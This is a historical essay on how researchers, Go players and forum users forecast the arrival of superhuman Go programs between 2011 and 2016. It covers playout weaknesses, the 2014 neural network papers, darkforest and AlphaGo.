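At least one programmer made this kind of calculation at the time. Hiroshi Yamashita wrote the Go program Aya and a shogi program that won three gold medals, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Hiroshi Yamashita*. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage recounted in a 2016 post, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, that Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage links to a document on supercomputer Go in the American Go Association's online library, evidently Peter Shotwell's history of the field, *A Time Line of Supercomputer Go*, which Shotwell updated in October 2011.

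Brundage does not report the gap or the rate Yamashita used, but the four-year forecast limits what they could have been. Four years implies a gap of four stones at one stone a year, or a little over five at Zen's pace from 2009 to 2012. Both gaps are within the range of ordinary estimates, so Yamashita did not need unusual assumptions to reach a date that most people would have found startling.

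In February 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage called the prediction one year off, and the result proved him right. He also drew the general lesson that extrapolations from data deserve more trust than experts' gut feelings. The Go record supports this only in part. Hearn also extrapolated, and got 2040, but his gut feeling of ten years was nearly right.

Hearn projected only the gains from hardware, while Yamashita projected the programs' actual progress, which also reflected what programmers had learned. Yamashita's forecast therefore allowed for future software improvements without specifying them, provided that they kept coming at the same rate.

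Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the best ratings from CGOS, a server on which Go programs play one another. It describes progress on the full board as slow up to 2012, followed by a big jump in 2016 with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The server was not running from 2012 to 2015, so the graph cannot show when the jump began. His forecast came close to the right year, but programs did not improve at the steady rate he had projected.

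### Christiano's five years

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, later worked out what a forecaster could have concluded in June 2012. Zen was then 5 dan on KGS, and Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year for decades. Christiano estimated that the best player in the world was less than five stones stronger than 5 dan, because professional ranks are so close together, and he thought Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya roughly confirmed this. Taken literally, the trend implied that programs would reach the level of the best player in about five years, or mid-2017, almost exactly when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

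Christiano allowed for an error of one or two stones, since rating systems differ. At one stone a year, that moves the date by one or two years, to between 2015 and 2019. He also separated the forecast for Zen from the forecast for computer Go as a whole. He thought Zen would have needed about six years, while AlphaGo took four. He believed that one person had written Zen alone, so a large team could be expected to do better than the trend.

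Christiano already knew the outcome when he chose which program, rate and gap to use for this reading, and someone in 2012 could reasonably have chosen differently. He took Zen's rank from Grace's paper, which did not appear until 2013. But the ranks themselves were public in June 2012, and Yamashita had already reached a similar answer without knowing the outcome.

### Two polls on a Go forum

Players on the forum Life in 19x19 also made forecasts from Zen's ranks, though mostly only one rank ahead. In a June 2011 poll in yoyoma's thread, 19 of 30 voters said a program would reach a consistent 6 dan within a year. Zen did so in about nine months.

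In March 2012 yoyoma asked the same question about 7 dan, in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*:

| Time until a consistent 7 dan | Votes |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 1 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 10 |
| 1 to 2 years | 11 |
| 2 to 3 years | 2 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0 |
| More than 5 years | 2 |
| "I'll quit Go first" | 1 |

The voters used the same reasoning that had worked in 2011, and 22 of the 27 expected 7 dan within two years. Zen reached that rank in January 2016, after three years and ten months. Nobody had chosen the correct answer, three to five years.

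The lack of doubters surprised yoyoma, who had voted for one to two years but was growing less sure as the ranks got higher. Another poster, hyperpape, explained why people had stopped doubting. A few years earlier, many had expected programs to jump into the dan ranks and then stall, but this had not happened. By now, even two years for one rank would be a major slowdown. He thought continued improvement was the best short-term prediction but was much less confident that it would last.

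His reason was the weakness of Monte Carlo search. He recalled a famous move by the Japanese champion Sakata that threatened to cut two stones apart from the unexpected side. Seeing why the move was good required reading a 21-move sequence, and he found it hard to imagine a Monte Carlo program playing at that level, because partly random playouts will almost never follow such a sequence correctly to the end. He wondered whether programs would have to combine playouts with something closer to the search used in chess. Mike Novack, who had been sceptical before Tromp's first match, thought everything depended on another breakthrough.

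### Why people still said ten years

People on the forum gave much longer estimates for reaching the level of the best human players than for reaching the next rank. In June 2011 a poster called palapiku found the programs' progress "stunning" and would not have been surprised if they reached 6 dan that year, but thought better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

These two expectations were consistent only if progress was about to slow sharply. Zen was then 4 dan in longer games, leaving a gap of three and a half to six stones. Closing it in ten years would mean gaining between a third and three-fifths of a rank a year. By palapiku's own account, Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier, so it had been gaining around two ranks a year in fast games. The ten-year guess therefore implied that programs would improve less than a third as fast from then on.

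Ten years was still considered optimistic. Shih-Chieh Huang, known as Aja, had written Erica, the 2010 Computer Olympiad champion. In his doctoral thesis, *New Heuristics for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2011), Huang wrote that the new search methods had brought so much progress that people "began to believe" programs would defeat the top human players after ten or twenty years. He presented this as a measure of how far the field had come, since nobody had considered Go programs strong before 2006. Huang later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol about five years after Huang finished the thesis.

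### The show of hands at the Turing centenary

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. About 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. During a panel discussion, someone asked when computers would beat people at Go, and the question went first to Ken Thompson, a winner who had also built chess machines.

Thompson began by recalling a world computer chess championship in about 1980, where the participants had to say when a program would beat the human world champion. He said everyone else was extremely optimistic, while he predicted 2011. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go. The story was a warning against optimism, but Thompson's own chess forecast was fourteen years too late, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

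The moderator then asked for a show of hands on how long it would take, starting at many decades and going down ten years at a time. A fair number of people raised their hands at ten years. Only one man thought it would take less than ten, and the audience laughed. Asked why, he said he simply believed that someone would solve it. He mentioned progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions, and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one.

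He was right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later. But he did not mention Zen, its ranks or its games against Takemiya three months earlier, so his answer is not evidence that anyone in the hall had followed the trend.

The show of hands did not measure how many Turing Award winners foresaw the result, so it does not support a figure of "0 of 33". Thirty-three winners were expected at the event, but nobody counted how many were in the hall for this panel, how many of them voted or what they chose. Other people voted too, and many in the audience never raised a hand. Some of those who didn't may have expected computers never to win, while others may have had no opinion or preferred not to give one in public.

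The question was also ambiguous, because "ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now", and the audience seems to have understood it both ways. On the first reading, everyone who raised a hand was correct, because the event happened within ten years. On the second, the people who chose ten years were predicting about 2022, which was five or six years too late. Someone who expected a computer champion in eight years could reasonably have voted for ten and then not raised a hand for less than ten, thinking that meant only a year or two.

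Thompson's introduction probably also pushed the answers later. He had the authority of a pioneer and had just described optimists who were wrong. The moderator started from a very large number, and people had to vote in front of distinguished colleagues. Even so, computer scientists who knew about Zen's 6 dan rank would hardly have laughed at an estimate of less than ten years. The episode is fair evidence that many leading computer scientists had not followed computer Go closely, though it is a poor guide to the views of those who had.

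### A textbook's missing ingredient

Specialists in machine learning could be pessimistic for better reasons. In a chapter on the future of the field, a 2012 textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards such as winning or losing a game, judged that such methods could hardly be used well for Go, where Monte Carlo tree search worked better. The reason it gave was that a program would struggle to learn an accurate value function, which is an evaluation function acquired from experience.

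The textbook explained this as a trade-off, because a more detailed evaluation takes longer to compute and leaves less time for search. It called for research into new methods that could learn to judge complex positions quite accurately and still run very fast. It cited some early work in chess, where programs had learned simple formulas that added up weighted features of a position.

Although this was not a forecast and gave no year, the textbook was more precise than most forecasts about what Go programs lacked. By October 2015 DeepMind had trained a neural network to judge Go positions, partly by having the program play against itself, and AlphaGo used it alongside playouts to beat Fan Hui.

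## The slowdown and the ten-year estimate, 2012 to 2015

After Zen beat Takemiya with four handicap stones in March 2012, programs almost stopped gaining on professionals. Three years later the best of them still needed four stones and often lost even with them. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought a program might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years". Bob Hearn had already found ten years intuitively reasonable in 2008, when programs needed nine stones.

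### Still four stones

Zen took until January 2016 to rise from 6 to 7 dan on KGS. In 2015 John Power, the Japan correspondent of the American Go E-Journal, still gave its rank as 5 or 6 dan.

Matches against professionals show the same halt. From 2013 the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the Nihon Ki-in ran a yearly event, the Densei-sen, in which the two best programs from the university's computer tournament played a famous professional. The table combines those games with others from computer-go.info:

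| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9p | 4 | Crazy Stone won |
| March 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio, 9p | 4 | Ishida won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9p | 4 | Crazy Stone won |
| March 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto, 9p | 4 | Yoda won |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9p | 4 | DolBaram won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9p | 3 | Cho won |
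| 2015 | Zen | Shimosaka Miori, 2p | 3 | Shimosaka won |
| 2015 | Zen | Chou Ping-chiang, 6p | 4 | Chou won 2–0 |
| 2015 | Zen | Chou Chun-hsun, 9p; Chang Kai-hsin, 5p; Yu Li-chun, 1p | 4 | Zen beat only Chang |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao, 7p | 4, 5, then 6 | Lian won the first two games |

In 2012 Zen and Crazy Stone won six of their eight four-stone games against professionals. In the table, the programs won four of eleven. (Both counts leave out a 2013 event in India, for which the site does not list which program played which game.) A program that had an even chance with four stones in March 2012 and then gained a stone a year would have won about nine of those eleven. The professionals differed in strength, so the two records are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of progress. No program on the site's list beat a professional at a three-stone handicap before 2016.

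Ishida, a former champion whose exact style had earned him the nickname "the Computer" in the 1970s, was 64 when he played. The Nihon Ki-in (2013) reported that Zen resigned against him and that Crazy Stone beat him by three points. Ishida judged Crazy Stone about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, quotes a New Yorker article reporting that he also called it "genius".

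Crazy Stone beat Yoda more comfortably than the margin of two and a half points suggests. The game record in *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014* (2014) shows that the program was ten points ahead on the board with only three small moves left. It then gave away seven points by playing inside its own territory, because Monte Carlo programs ignore the margin of victory.

The programs looked weaker in games without a handicap against amateurs. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. A program as strong as Dickhut would do that badly in both matches about one time in ten. The programs won a quarter of their games against him. If a player one stone stronger wins two-thirds of games without a handicap, that puts the programs about one and a half stones below Dickhut, at 4 or 5 dan. Zen did better against another 6 dan, Chen Wen-chih, beating him 2–1 in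 Istanbul in 2015.

### What the playouts got wrong

Programmers had a good idea of what was holding their programs back. In *Challenges in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Müller (2011) went through games that his program Fuego had lost to strong players. He concluded that Monte Carlo tree search had hit "some major road blocks", and that both its playouts and its search were fundamentally flawed.

One weakness was in capturing races between two groups, which MoGo also handled badly. Suppose Black needs four more moves to capture White's group, and White needs five to capture Black's. Black wins the race even if White starts. But if a playout makes those nine moves in random order, Black finishes first only when the last move is White's, which happens five times in nine. The program therefore gives Black a 56 percent chance of winning a race that Black cannot lose with correct play. Müller found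 that such races had mostly random results in Fuego's playouts. In a 9 by 9 game in 2010, Fuego was winning against a 9-dan professional until move 40, when it made a mistake that lost a race covering much of the board.

Playouts also misjudged seki, or mutual life. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last empty points, and whoever plays there first loses their own stones. Good players leave the area alone, and both groups live. Moves in a playout are partly random, so one side will sooner or later play there. The rule against filling one's own eyes does not prevent this, because the shared points are not eyes.

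A third weakness appeared when several groups were safe at once. Playing Black in two of its 2010 games, Fuego lost quickly after White had made two safe groups by about move 10, because its evaluation took a long time to reflect that both would live. Suppose White needs every group to survive in order to win, and each survives in 70 percent of playouts:

| White's safe groups | All survive | Black's apparent chance of winning |
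|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 3 | 34% | 66% |

The program correctly calculates that Black is losing when there is one group, but when there are two, the same small error in each fight makes Black appear slightly ahead in a lost game.

A deeper search should correct the error, but the program used a single search tree for the whole board. If two fights each consist of five attacks and five answers, a person can read them separately. A program that treats every order of play as different has 252 ways to combine them. With three such fights, it has 756,756. In two games on the 13 by 13 board, Fuego misjudged several fights in the same direction, and its estimate of the score was off by about 20 points.

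Long sequences caused trouble even in a single fight, because one wrong move can reverse the result. In his conference talk *Computer Go Research*, Müller (2015) cited a remark by Hideki Kato of the Zen team that 99 percent is not enough when humans are completely correct. A player who finds each move 99 percent of the time will play a 21-move sequence, like the one behind Sakata's famous move, correctly only 81 percent of the time.

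These weaknesses mattered even on the smallest boards. In November 2012 Zen played six 9 by 9 games against three professionals and lost them all. Müller attributed the losses to the professionals' ability to search the critical lines more deeply. In February 2014 Zen lost four more games, one by half a point. Power (2014) reports in *The Power Report (Part 4)* that one of Zen's programmers then said it would take another ten years to catch up with professionals at 9 by 9 Go. Five months later Schaeffer and colleagues rated programs equal to the best professionals on that board.

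### Huang and Müller's test

Müller and Aja Huang, who wrote Erica, prepared 35 positions on the 9 by 9 board to measure two of these weaknesses. Twenty of the positions had a seki and 15 had two safe groups. In May 2012 Huang sent them to the computer-go email list and asked other programmers to run their programs on them. The seki test checked the move a program chose, while the test with two safe groups checked its numerical evaluation.

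Huang already had results for Fuego, Pachi, The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go, and wrote that the programs "all failed in many cases". Coulom tried Crazy Stone on the seki positions. Its evaluation was rarely right, so he suspected that many of its correct answers were lucky. Huang and Müller presented their paper in Yokohama in 2013. Müller summarised the result in his 2015 talk, saying that most programs could resolve one life-and-death fight but not two at the same time.

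One of the 15 positions with two safe groups later proved faulty because Black could kill one of the groups. The authors had also chosen positions that were hard for programs, so the failures do not show how often such positions decide real games. But a strong opponent could create them deliberately, and in Fuego's 2010 losses White had needed only about ten moves to do so.

### The forecasts of 2014 and 2015

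In March 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda, the journalist Alan Levinovitz, writing for Wired, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions" (reproduced in the blog post *The Mystery of Go*, 2014). Levinovitz thought that even ten years might be too optimistic. He found programmers virtually unanimous that computers would win eventually, but many Go players doubted it. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, told him that people who knew the strength of professionals were "not so sure".

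The website Big Think summarised the article by saying that experts predicted computer dominance was at least ten years away. Coulom was only one expert, and he said "maybe ten years", not at least ten.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar estimate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

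Other researchers gave no date. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013), Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud described programs as "still by far weaker" than the best humans, although the gap had shrunk greatly. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that progress had slowed in the past few years, but said researchers were still optimistic that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans. They rated programs as superhuman at chess and Othello, but only as strong amateurs at full-board Go.

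In his 2015 talk, weeks before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Müller said that the gap to the best humans was still large. He showed the games researcher Simon Lucas's forecast, which proved correct, that a program would win a match against top players in less than ten years, and asked the audience for their own forecasts. He added that this might never happen, citing shogi and Chinese chess. Since programs already equalled the best professionals at Chinese chess, he probably meant that people might never arrange such a match, not that programs would never be strong enough.

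In June 2015, phillip1882 (2015) asked players on the forum Life in 19x19 to predict the year computers would reach 9 dan, in a poll titled *when do you think computers 9 dan?* Three chose 2020, eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later. The median vote was 2025, again ten years away. Some voters may have had different targets in mind, because phillip1882 did not specify which kind of 9 dan.

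A poster called Pippen gave a range of 2030 to 2100. The early date assumed a breakthrough soon. Without one, Pippen expected computers to win by sheer speed, and imagined a program running a trillion playouts a second. Crazy Stone ran about 360 million playouts in its game against Ishida, according to The New Yorker, or 100,000 a second if it spent an hour thinking. Reaching a trillion a second would require a machine ten million times as fast. That would take about 23 doublings, or 35 years if computers doubled in speed every eighteen months. Pippen's reasoning therefore gives a date of about 2050, provided the extra playouts would have overcome the programs' weaknesses.

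Another poster, hyperpape, voted for 2030 in the mistaken belief that a program had just beaten Cho Chikun with a three-stone handicap. Someone pointed out that Cho had won that game, and hyperpape acknowledged the error.

### A smaller gap and a slower rate

The unchanged estimate is easier to understand as the remaining gap divided by the rate of progress. At the long-run rate of one stone a year, Hearn's eight-stone gap in 2008 would take eight years to close. By 2014 programs had narrowed the gap to perhaps four stones, but progress had slowed so much that closing it could easily take another ten years.

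A forecaster in mid-2015 could have chosen among several rates. The table shows the number of years to an even game with the best players, starting from 5 dan in longer games:

| Rate of progress | Gap of 2½ stones | 4 stones | 5 stones | 7 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ranks in three years (Zen, 2009–2012) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Four ranks in six years (Zen, 2009–2015) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One rank in four years (roughly Zen's pace after 2012) | 10 | 16 | 20 | 28 |

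Coulom's estimate of ten years is well within this range. Anyone who gave more weight to progress since 2012 than to earlier progress had good reason to expect a wait of at least ten years, so his estimate was reasonable given the record.

But the slowdown cannot explain every ten-year estimate. The forum poster palapiku had also guessed ten years in June 2011, when Zen was gaining about two ranks a year. Bostrom still assumed a gain of one dan a year in 2014, although Zen's rank had hardly changed for two years.

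### How far away the best players were

If programs improved by one dan a year, Bostrom's ten-year estimate implies a gap of about ten stones. The four-stone games suggested a gap less than half that size. Bostrom may have mistakenly counted each professional rank as a full dan, which would make the gap about ten ranks, but he does not explain the figure in the book's short passage on Go.

A four-stone handicap was itself hard to interpret. In a May 2014 forum thread about the Wired article, *Man vs Machine article in wired* (yoyoma, 2014), hyperpape remarked that people who did not play Go thought four stones was either massive or quite small. Wei's blog post made the second mistake, taking Crazy Stone's win over Ishida as proof that computers had overtaken humans.

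Experienced players mostly warned against underestimating the gap. John Fairbairn wrote that amateurs who take a four-stone handicap against a professional see themselves as Formula 3 drivers facing a Formula 1 driver, but are closer to good go-kart drivers. HermanHiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, compared each stone to a fifteen-minute head start in a marathon. The best programs then needed four stones, or an hour's start, but cutting a marathon time from four hours to three is much harder than cutting it from six to five.

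Guesses about the strength of the best professionals varied even more. In another forum thread, *When a pro really tries*, players discussed whether Lee Sedol was 9, 11 or 15 stones stronger than a 1 dan on KGS. A 5 dan program would then be 5, 7 or 11 stones weaker than Lee. At one stone a year, it would take 11 years to make up the largest gap, which is close to Bostrom's forecast.

The Densei-sen could not show how far programs were from strong active professionals, because its famous players were past their best. Ishida had won his titles some forty years earlier. When DolBaram played Lian Xiao in November 2015, it lost with four and five handicap stones and won only with six. Three games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the gap to a strong active professional was larger than the games against former champions implied.

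Someone who expected steady progress could still say ten years because they were unsure how large the gap was. But that uncertainty does not explain why the estimate stayed at ten years as programs improved, unless people also kept raising their estimates of the gap.

### Flaws without a known cure

Many people did not expect programs to close the remaining gap steadily. One poster in phillip1882's thread wrote that Go programs had advanced in jumps. Knowledge-based programs had stalled at about 6 kyu, Monte Carlo tree search had immediately raised the level to about 1 kyu, and years of tuning had then taken programs to about 6 dan. The poster thought this method was close to diminishing returns and called the date of the next jump "unpredictable".

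A forecast that depends on a breakthrough, unlike one based on a trend, need not get shorter as years pass. If the needed idea has a 7 percent chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is about ten years, and it is still about ten years after a year passes without the idea. Nobody is known to have made this calculation, but it shows how sensible people could keep giving the same estimate. It also fits the very wide ranges, such as Pippen's.

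The researchers who knew the programs' weaknesses best had no agreed way to fix them. Adding Go knowledge to the playouts helped, as it had in Zen, but Müller worried in 2011 that this could become a "knowledge arms race" and return the field to "the bad old days" of hand-written rules. Traditional search could already solve many local fights exactly, but programmers did not know how to use the answers in the playouts. Researchers also knew little about how playouts worked in detail or why some worked better than others, so in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller (2013) counted the blunders in Fuego's playouts and the points those blunders lost.

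A good evaluation function could have avoided many of these problems. In *Mastering the Game of Go* (March 2016), Müller recalled that before AlphaGo, researchers had considered it hopeless to use Go knowledge to evaluate positions.

In May 2014 a reader of the blog post that quoted Coulom asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning for Go. The reader added that the approach "would not achieve state-of-the-art results" but would be interesting to watch. Seventeen months later, AlphaGo used both techniques to beat Fan Hui.

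### Small teams and ordinary computers

As in the 1990s, most forecasters assumed that few people would work on Go. In his 2015 talk, Müller complained that many programmers did not publish or discuss their work enough, and that there was "no coordinated effort to build a top program". In 1998 he had already called the structure of the Go programming community an obstacle at least as serious as the technical ones.

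There was still little money in computer Go. Crazy Stone's prize at the first Densei-sen was 200,000 yen, about US$2,000. Coulom had a 64-core computer for the game against Ishida, according to the forum thread *Crazystone with H4 beats Ishida* (2013), but programs often ran on much less. The *Ninety-third KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2013) and the *Spring 2015 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015) list Hiroshi Yamashita's program Aya on the same model of six-core processor. In the 2015 event, Crazy Stone used 18 rented cores and DolBaram used 12. Zen had 26 cores in 2011 and 20 in early 2016, although the later ones were faster.

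At least one forecast took resources into account. A commenter on *The Mystery of Go* thought ten more years "should do the trick", but found the date hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small. Coulom and Bostrom did not mention resources in their short remarks, so we can only guess that they expected resources to stay the same. That would have been reasonable, since small teams had written nearly all the leading programs for two decades.

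More hardware alone would not have been enough. A version of Fuego could run on 2,000 cores, over a hundred times the number rented for Crazy Stone in 2015, yet it finished outside the top two at the Tokyo tournament in both 2014 and 2015. Programmers also needed a better method, and a larger team could search for one faster. In 2016, Müller described AlphaGo as "big Science", with dozens of developers and millions of dollars in hardware and computing costs. A forecast based on projects with one or two programmers could not account for an effort of that size, even if its estimates of the gap and the rate of improvement were right.

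## Neural networks and shorter forecasts, 2014 to January 2016

In December 2014 two research groups published neural networks that played Go at club level without looking ahead. Go programmers were impressed, but hardly any of them gave a new date for when a computer would become champion. The shortest forecast of the period, at most five years, comes from an account Miles Brundage wrote after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

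### How a network learns to choose moves

A convolutional neural network processes a Go board much as it would a photograph. The program first converts the position into several 19-by-19 grids of numbers. One grid, for example, has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else.

The network then slides small filters over these grids. A filter is a square of adjustable numbers, called weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. At each point, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The totals form a new grid, with high values where the stones match the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to the new grids, so it can detect patterns made up of smaller ones. With each layer, the value at a point also depends on a larger area of the board. After one layer of 5 by 5 filters and eleven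 of 3 by 3, it can depend on stones up to thirteen points away.

The last layer gives each of the 361 points a score, s, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a move = e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all moves)

If there were only three moves, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 percent.

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the computer takes a position from an expert's game, compares the network's probabilities with the move the expert played, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that move more probable. It repeats this for millions of positions. Researchers then test the network on games they left out of training. Microsoft's 2006 program had also learned from expert games, but it matched patterns of stones, whereas a deep network learns which features to look for.

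Such a network could supply judgement that playouts lacked. A playout takes only millionths of a second to choose each move, so a network is far too slow to use there, but a program can use one in the search tree to select the few moves worth examining. One of the 2014 networks ranked the expert's move among the ten most probable 94 percent of the time. Examining ten moves at each turn instead of 250 cuts a three-move search from 15.6 million positions to 1,000. If the misses are independent, the search still includes all three expert moves 83 percent of the time.

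### Two papers in December 2014

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey trained one eight-layer network on professional games and another on games by strong players on KGS. Each set contained about 16.5 million positions, and training took four days on a single graphics card. The networks predicted 41 percent of the professionals' moves and 44 percent of the KGS players' moves. The previous records were about 37 and 41 percent.

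Earlier move predictors had generally played badly, because a program that finds an expert's move half the time can still lose with its other moves. These networks beat GNU Go, a knowledge-based program, in 85 to 91 percent of games, and won 12 to 14 percent of games against the Monte Carlo program Fuego. Clark and Storkey, of the University of Edinburgh, estimated that the networks played at 4 or 5 kyu. They said the most obvious next step was to add such a network to a search program, and thought the result could surpass existing programs.

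Days later, a group that included Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind reported a stronger network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014). They used 29.4 million positions from KGS games and a twelve-layer network, which predicted 55 percent of expert moves. Huang, a 6 dan amateur, predicted 52 percent on a random sample, a difference within the margin of error.

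Maddison and colleagues improved on Clark and Storkey's 44 percent partly because their network's input included the locations of the last few moves, which helps since players often reply nearby. Clark and Storkey left this information out because they wanted the network to base its predictions on the arrangement of the stones. Silver guessed that they would have reached nearly 50 percent if they had included it.

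Small gains in accuracy produced large gains in strength. A three-layer network predicted 48 percent of moves and beat GNU Go in 62 percent of games, while the twelve-layer network beat it in 97 percent. Without any search, the twelve-layer network played about evenly with MoGo running 100,000 playouts a move. But it misjudged whether large groups were alive, and it won only about one game in eight or nine against Fuego and Pachi with the same number of playouts. When Maddison and colleagues added a simple Monte Carlo search, the combined program beat the network alone in 87 percent of games.

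### Facebook's darkforest

Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University published the next advance in November 2015. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained networks to predict the next three moves instead of one. They reached an accuracy of 57 percent, and the win rates below belong to darkfores2, the strongest version of their program darkforest:

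| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Wins against Fuego 1.1, 10 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey | 41–44% | 85–91% | 12–14% |
| Maddison and colleagues | 55% | 97% | 33% |
| Tian and Zhu | 57% | 100% | 93% |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because Maddison and colleagues ran Fuego on a faster computer.

On KGS, darkfores2 held a rank of 3 dan without search, six or seven ranks above the 4 or 5 kyu that Clark and Storkey had estimated for their network little more than a year earlier. The best programs had almost stopped improving in that time, but the networks were still catching up with them, and early ranks are easier to gain. By January 2016, Tian and Zhu's version with Monte Carlo search was 5 dan, about level with Zen. It had won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it four stones, the same handicap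 that programs had needed since 2012.

It took third place in that month's KGS tournament and, according to Tian and Zhu, would have won if not for a bug in its time management. One remaining weakness they listed was that its search considered only the network's top three to five moves, which sometimes left out the one move that would save or kill a group.

### What people predicted at the time

The press was the most confident. An MIT Technology Review article said that neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players, but said only that this was a matter of time, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014). In *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, the economist Arnold Kling responded to the Technology Review article. He thought the world of Go was about to be "completely upended" if the researchers were as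 close to success as the article indicated.

Go players and programmers talked more about stones and methods than about years. In the 2014 thread *Teaching a convolutional deep network to play go*, the poster RBerenguel expected a program to gain at least one stone from adding a network to its search. A one-stone gain would not have shortened a forecast by much. If closing a four-stone gap takes ten years, closing a three-stone gap at the same rate takes seven and a half. In the same thread, Mike Novack, who had been waiting for another breakthrough since 2012, called the result great news about a possible way beyond Monte Carlo tree search but, like RBerenguel, gave no date.

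Huang (2014) announced the DeepMind paper on the computer-go email list, where Hiroshi Yamashita called the results "incredible". Yamashita thought that combining its neural network with the playouts from Huang's program Erica would produce a contender for the strongest program. Hideki Kato of the Zen team disagreed, arguing that a program's strength depends mainly on how correctly its playouts handle life and death, and that better advice about moves "helps a little". The chess programmer Joona Kiiski made the same objection in a TalkChess thread about Clark and Storkey's paper, warning of "overoptimism".

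They were right that a network that suggests moves does not show who is winning, but their argument depended on playouts remaining the only way to find out.

The programmer Anders Kierulf discussed darkforest in a blog post of 25 November 2015, *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf 2015). He thought Zen and Crazy Stone had nothing to worry about while Facebook and Google looked for general solutions to general problems. If the companies decided to beat the strongest humans and focused on Go itself, he wrote, "it will get interesting." AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui seven weeks earlier, but DeepMind had not yet announced the result.

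In December, Cade Metz reported in Wired that Google and Facebook were racing to solve the game, as the American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015) noted. Rémi Coulom told Metz that a combination of networks and tree search would eventually succeed. He knew that Demis Hassabis had promised a surprise, and he expected a significant step, but he doubted that Google could so quickly produce a program able to beat the top players.

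The best numerical record comes from Metaculus, a website where users give probabilities for future events. The question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) opened on 22 December and attracted 131 forecasters. The forecast rose from 30 percent before the Fan Hui news to 90 percent afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

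A 30 percent chance for a single year is not pessimistic, since the cumulative chance would have passed 50 percent by the end of 2017 if the yearly chance had stayed the same. However, the question concerned a win against any professional, so the forecast is little evidence of when users expected a program to beat the world champion. Hassabis's hint may also have raised the figure.

### Three forecasts in Brundage's account

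Brundage's 2016 post describes three more optimistic opinions from before the announcement. At a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in January 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most.

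Bowling's forecast was much stronger than Coulom's "maybe ten years" because it set an upper limit of January 2020, and it was correct. The two neural network papers had appeared about a month before the conversation and may have influenced him, but Brundage does not give Bowling's reasons.

The second opinion came from a gathering of game-AI experts in about early 2015. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for video games, recalled that the experts there generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress in Go. This forecast was conditional and undated, but it covered a possibility that most forecasters who gave dates had ignored. A forecaster who accepted it would have tried to estimate how likely such an effort was.

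Brundage also wrote that he and others had objected on Twitter and elsewhere, well before the announcement, that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified, but he does not say what date they preferred. Brundage (2015) had already argued in *Modeling progress in AI*, in December 2015, for more rigorous forecasts that account for hardware, better algorithms and human effort.

Brundage reported all three opinions after AlphaGo had won, while arguing that the result should have been less surprising, so he had no need to mention anyone he had met who expected a longer wait. Bowling's answer is still good evidence that at least one leading researcher expected success within a few years, but it doesn't show how common that view was.

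### What AlphaGo added

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the policy networks and value networks that AlphaGo used. A policy network suggests moves, as the 2014 networks did. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search does not have to rely entirely on playouts.

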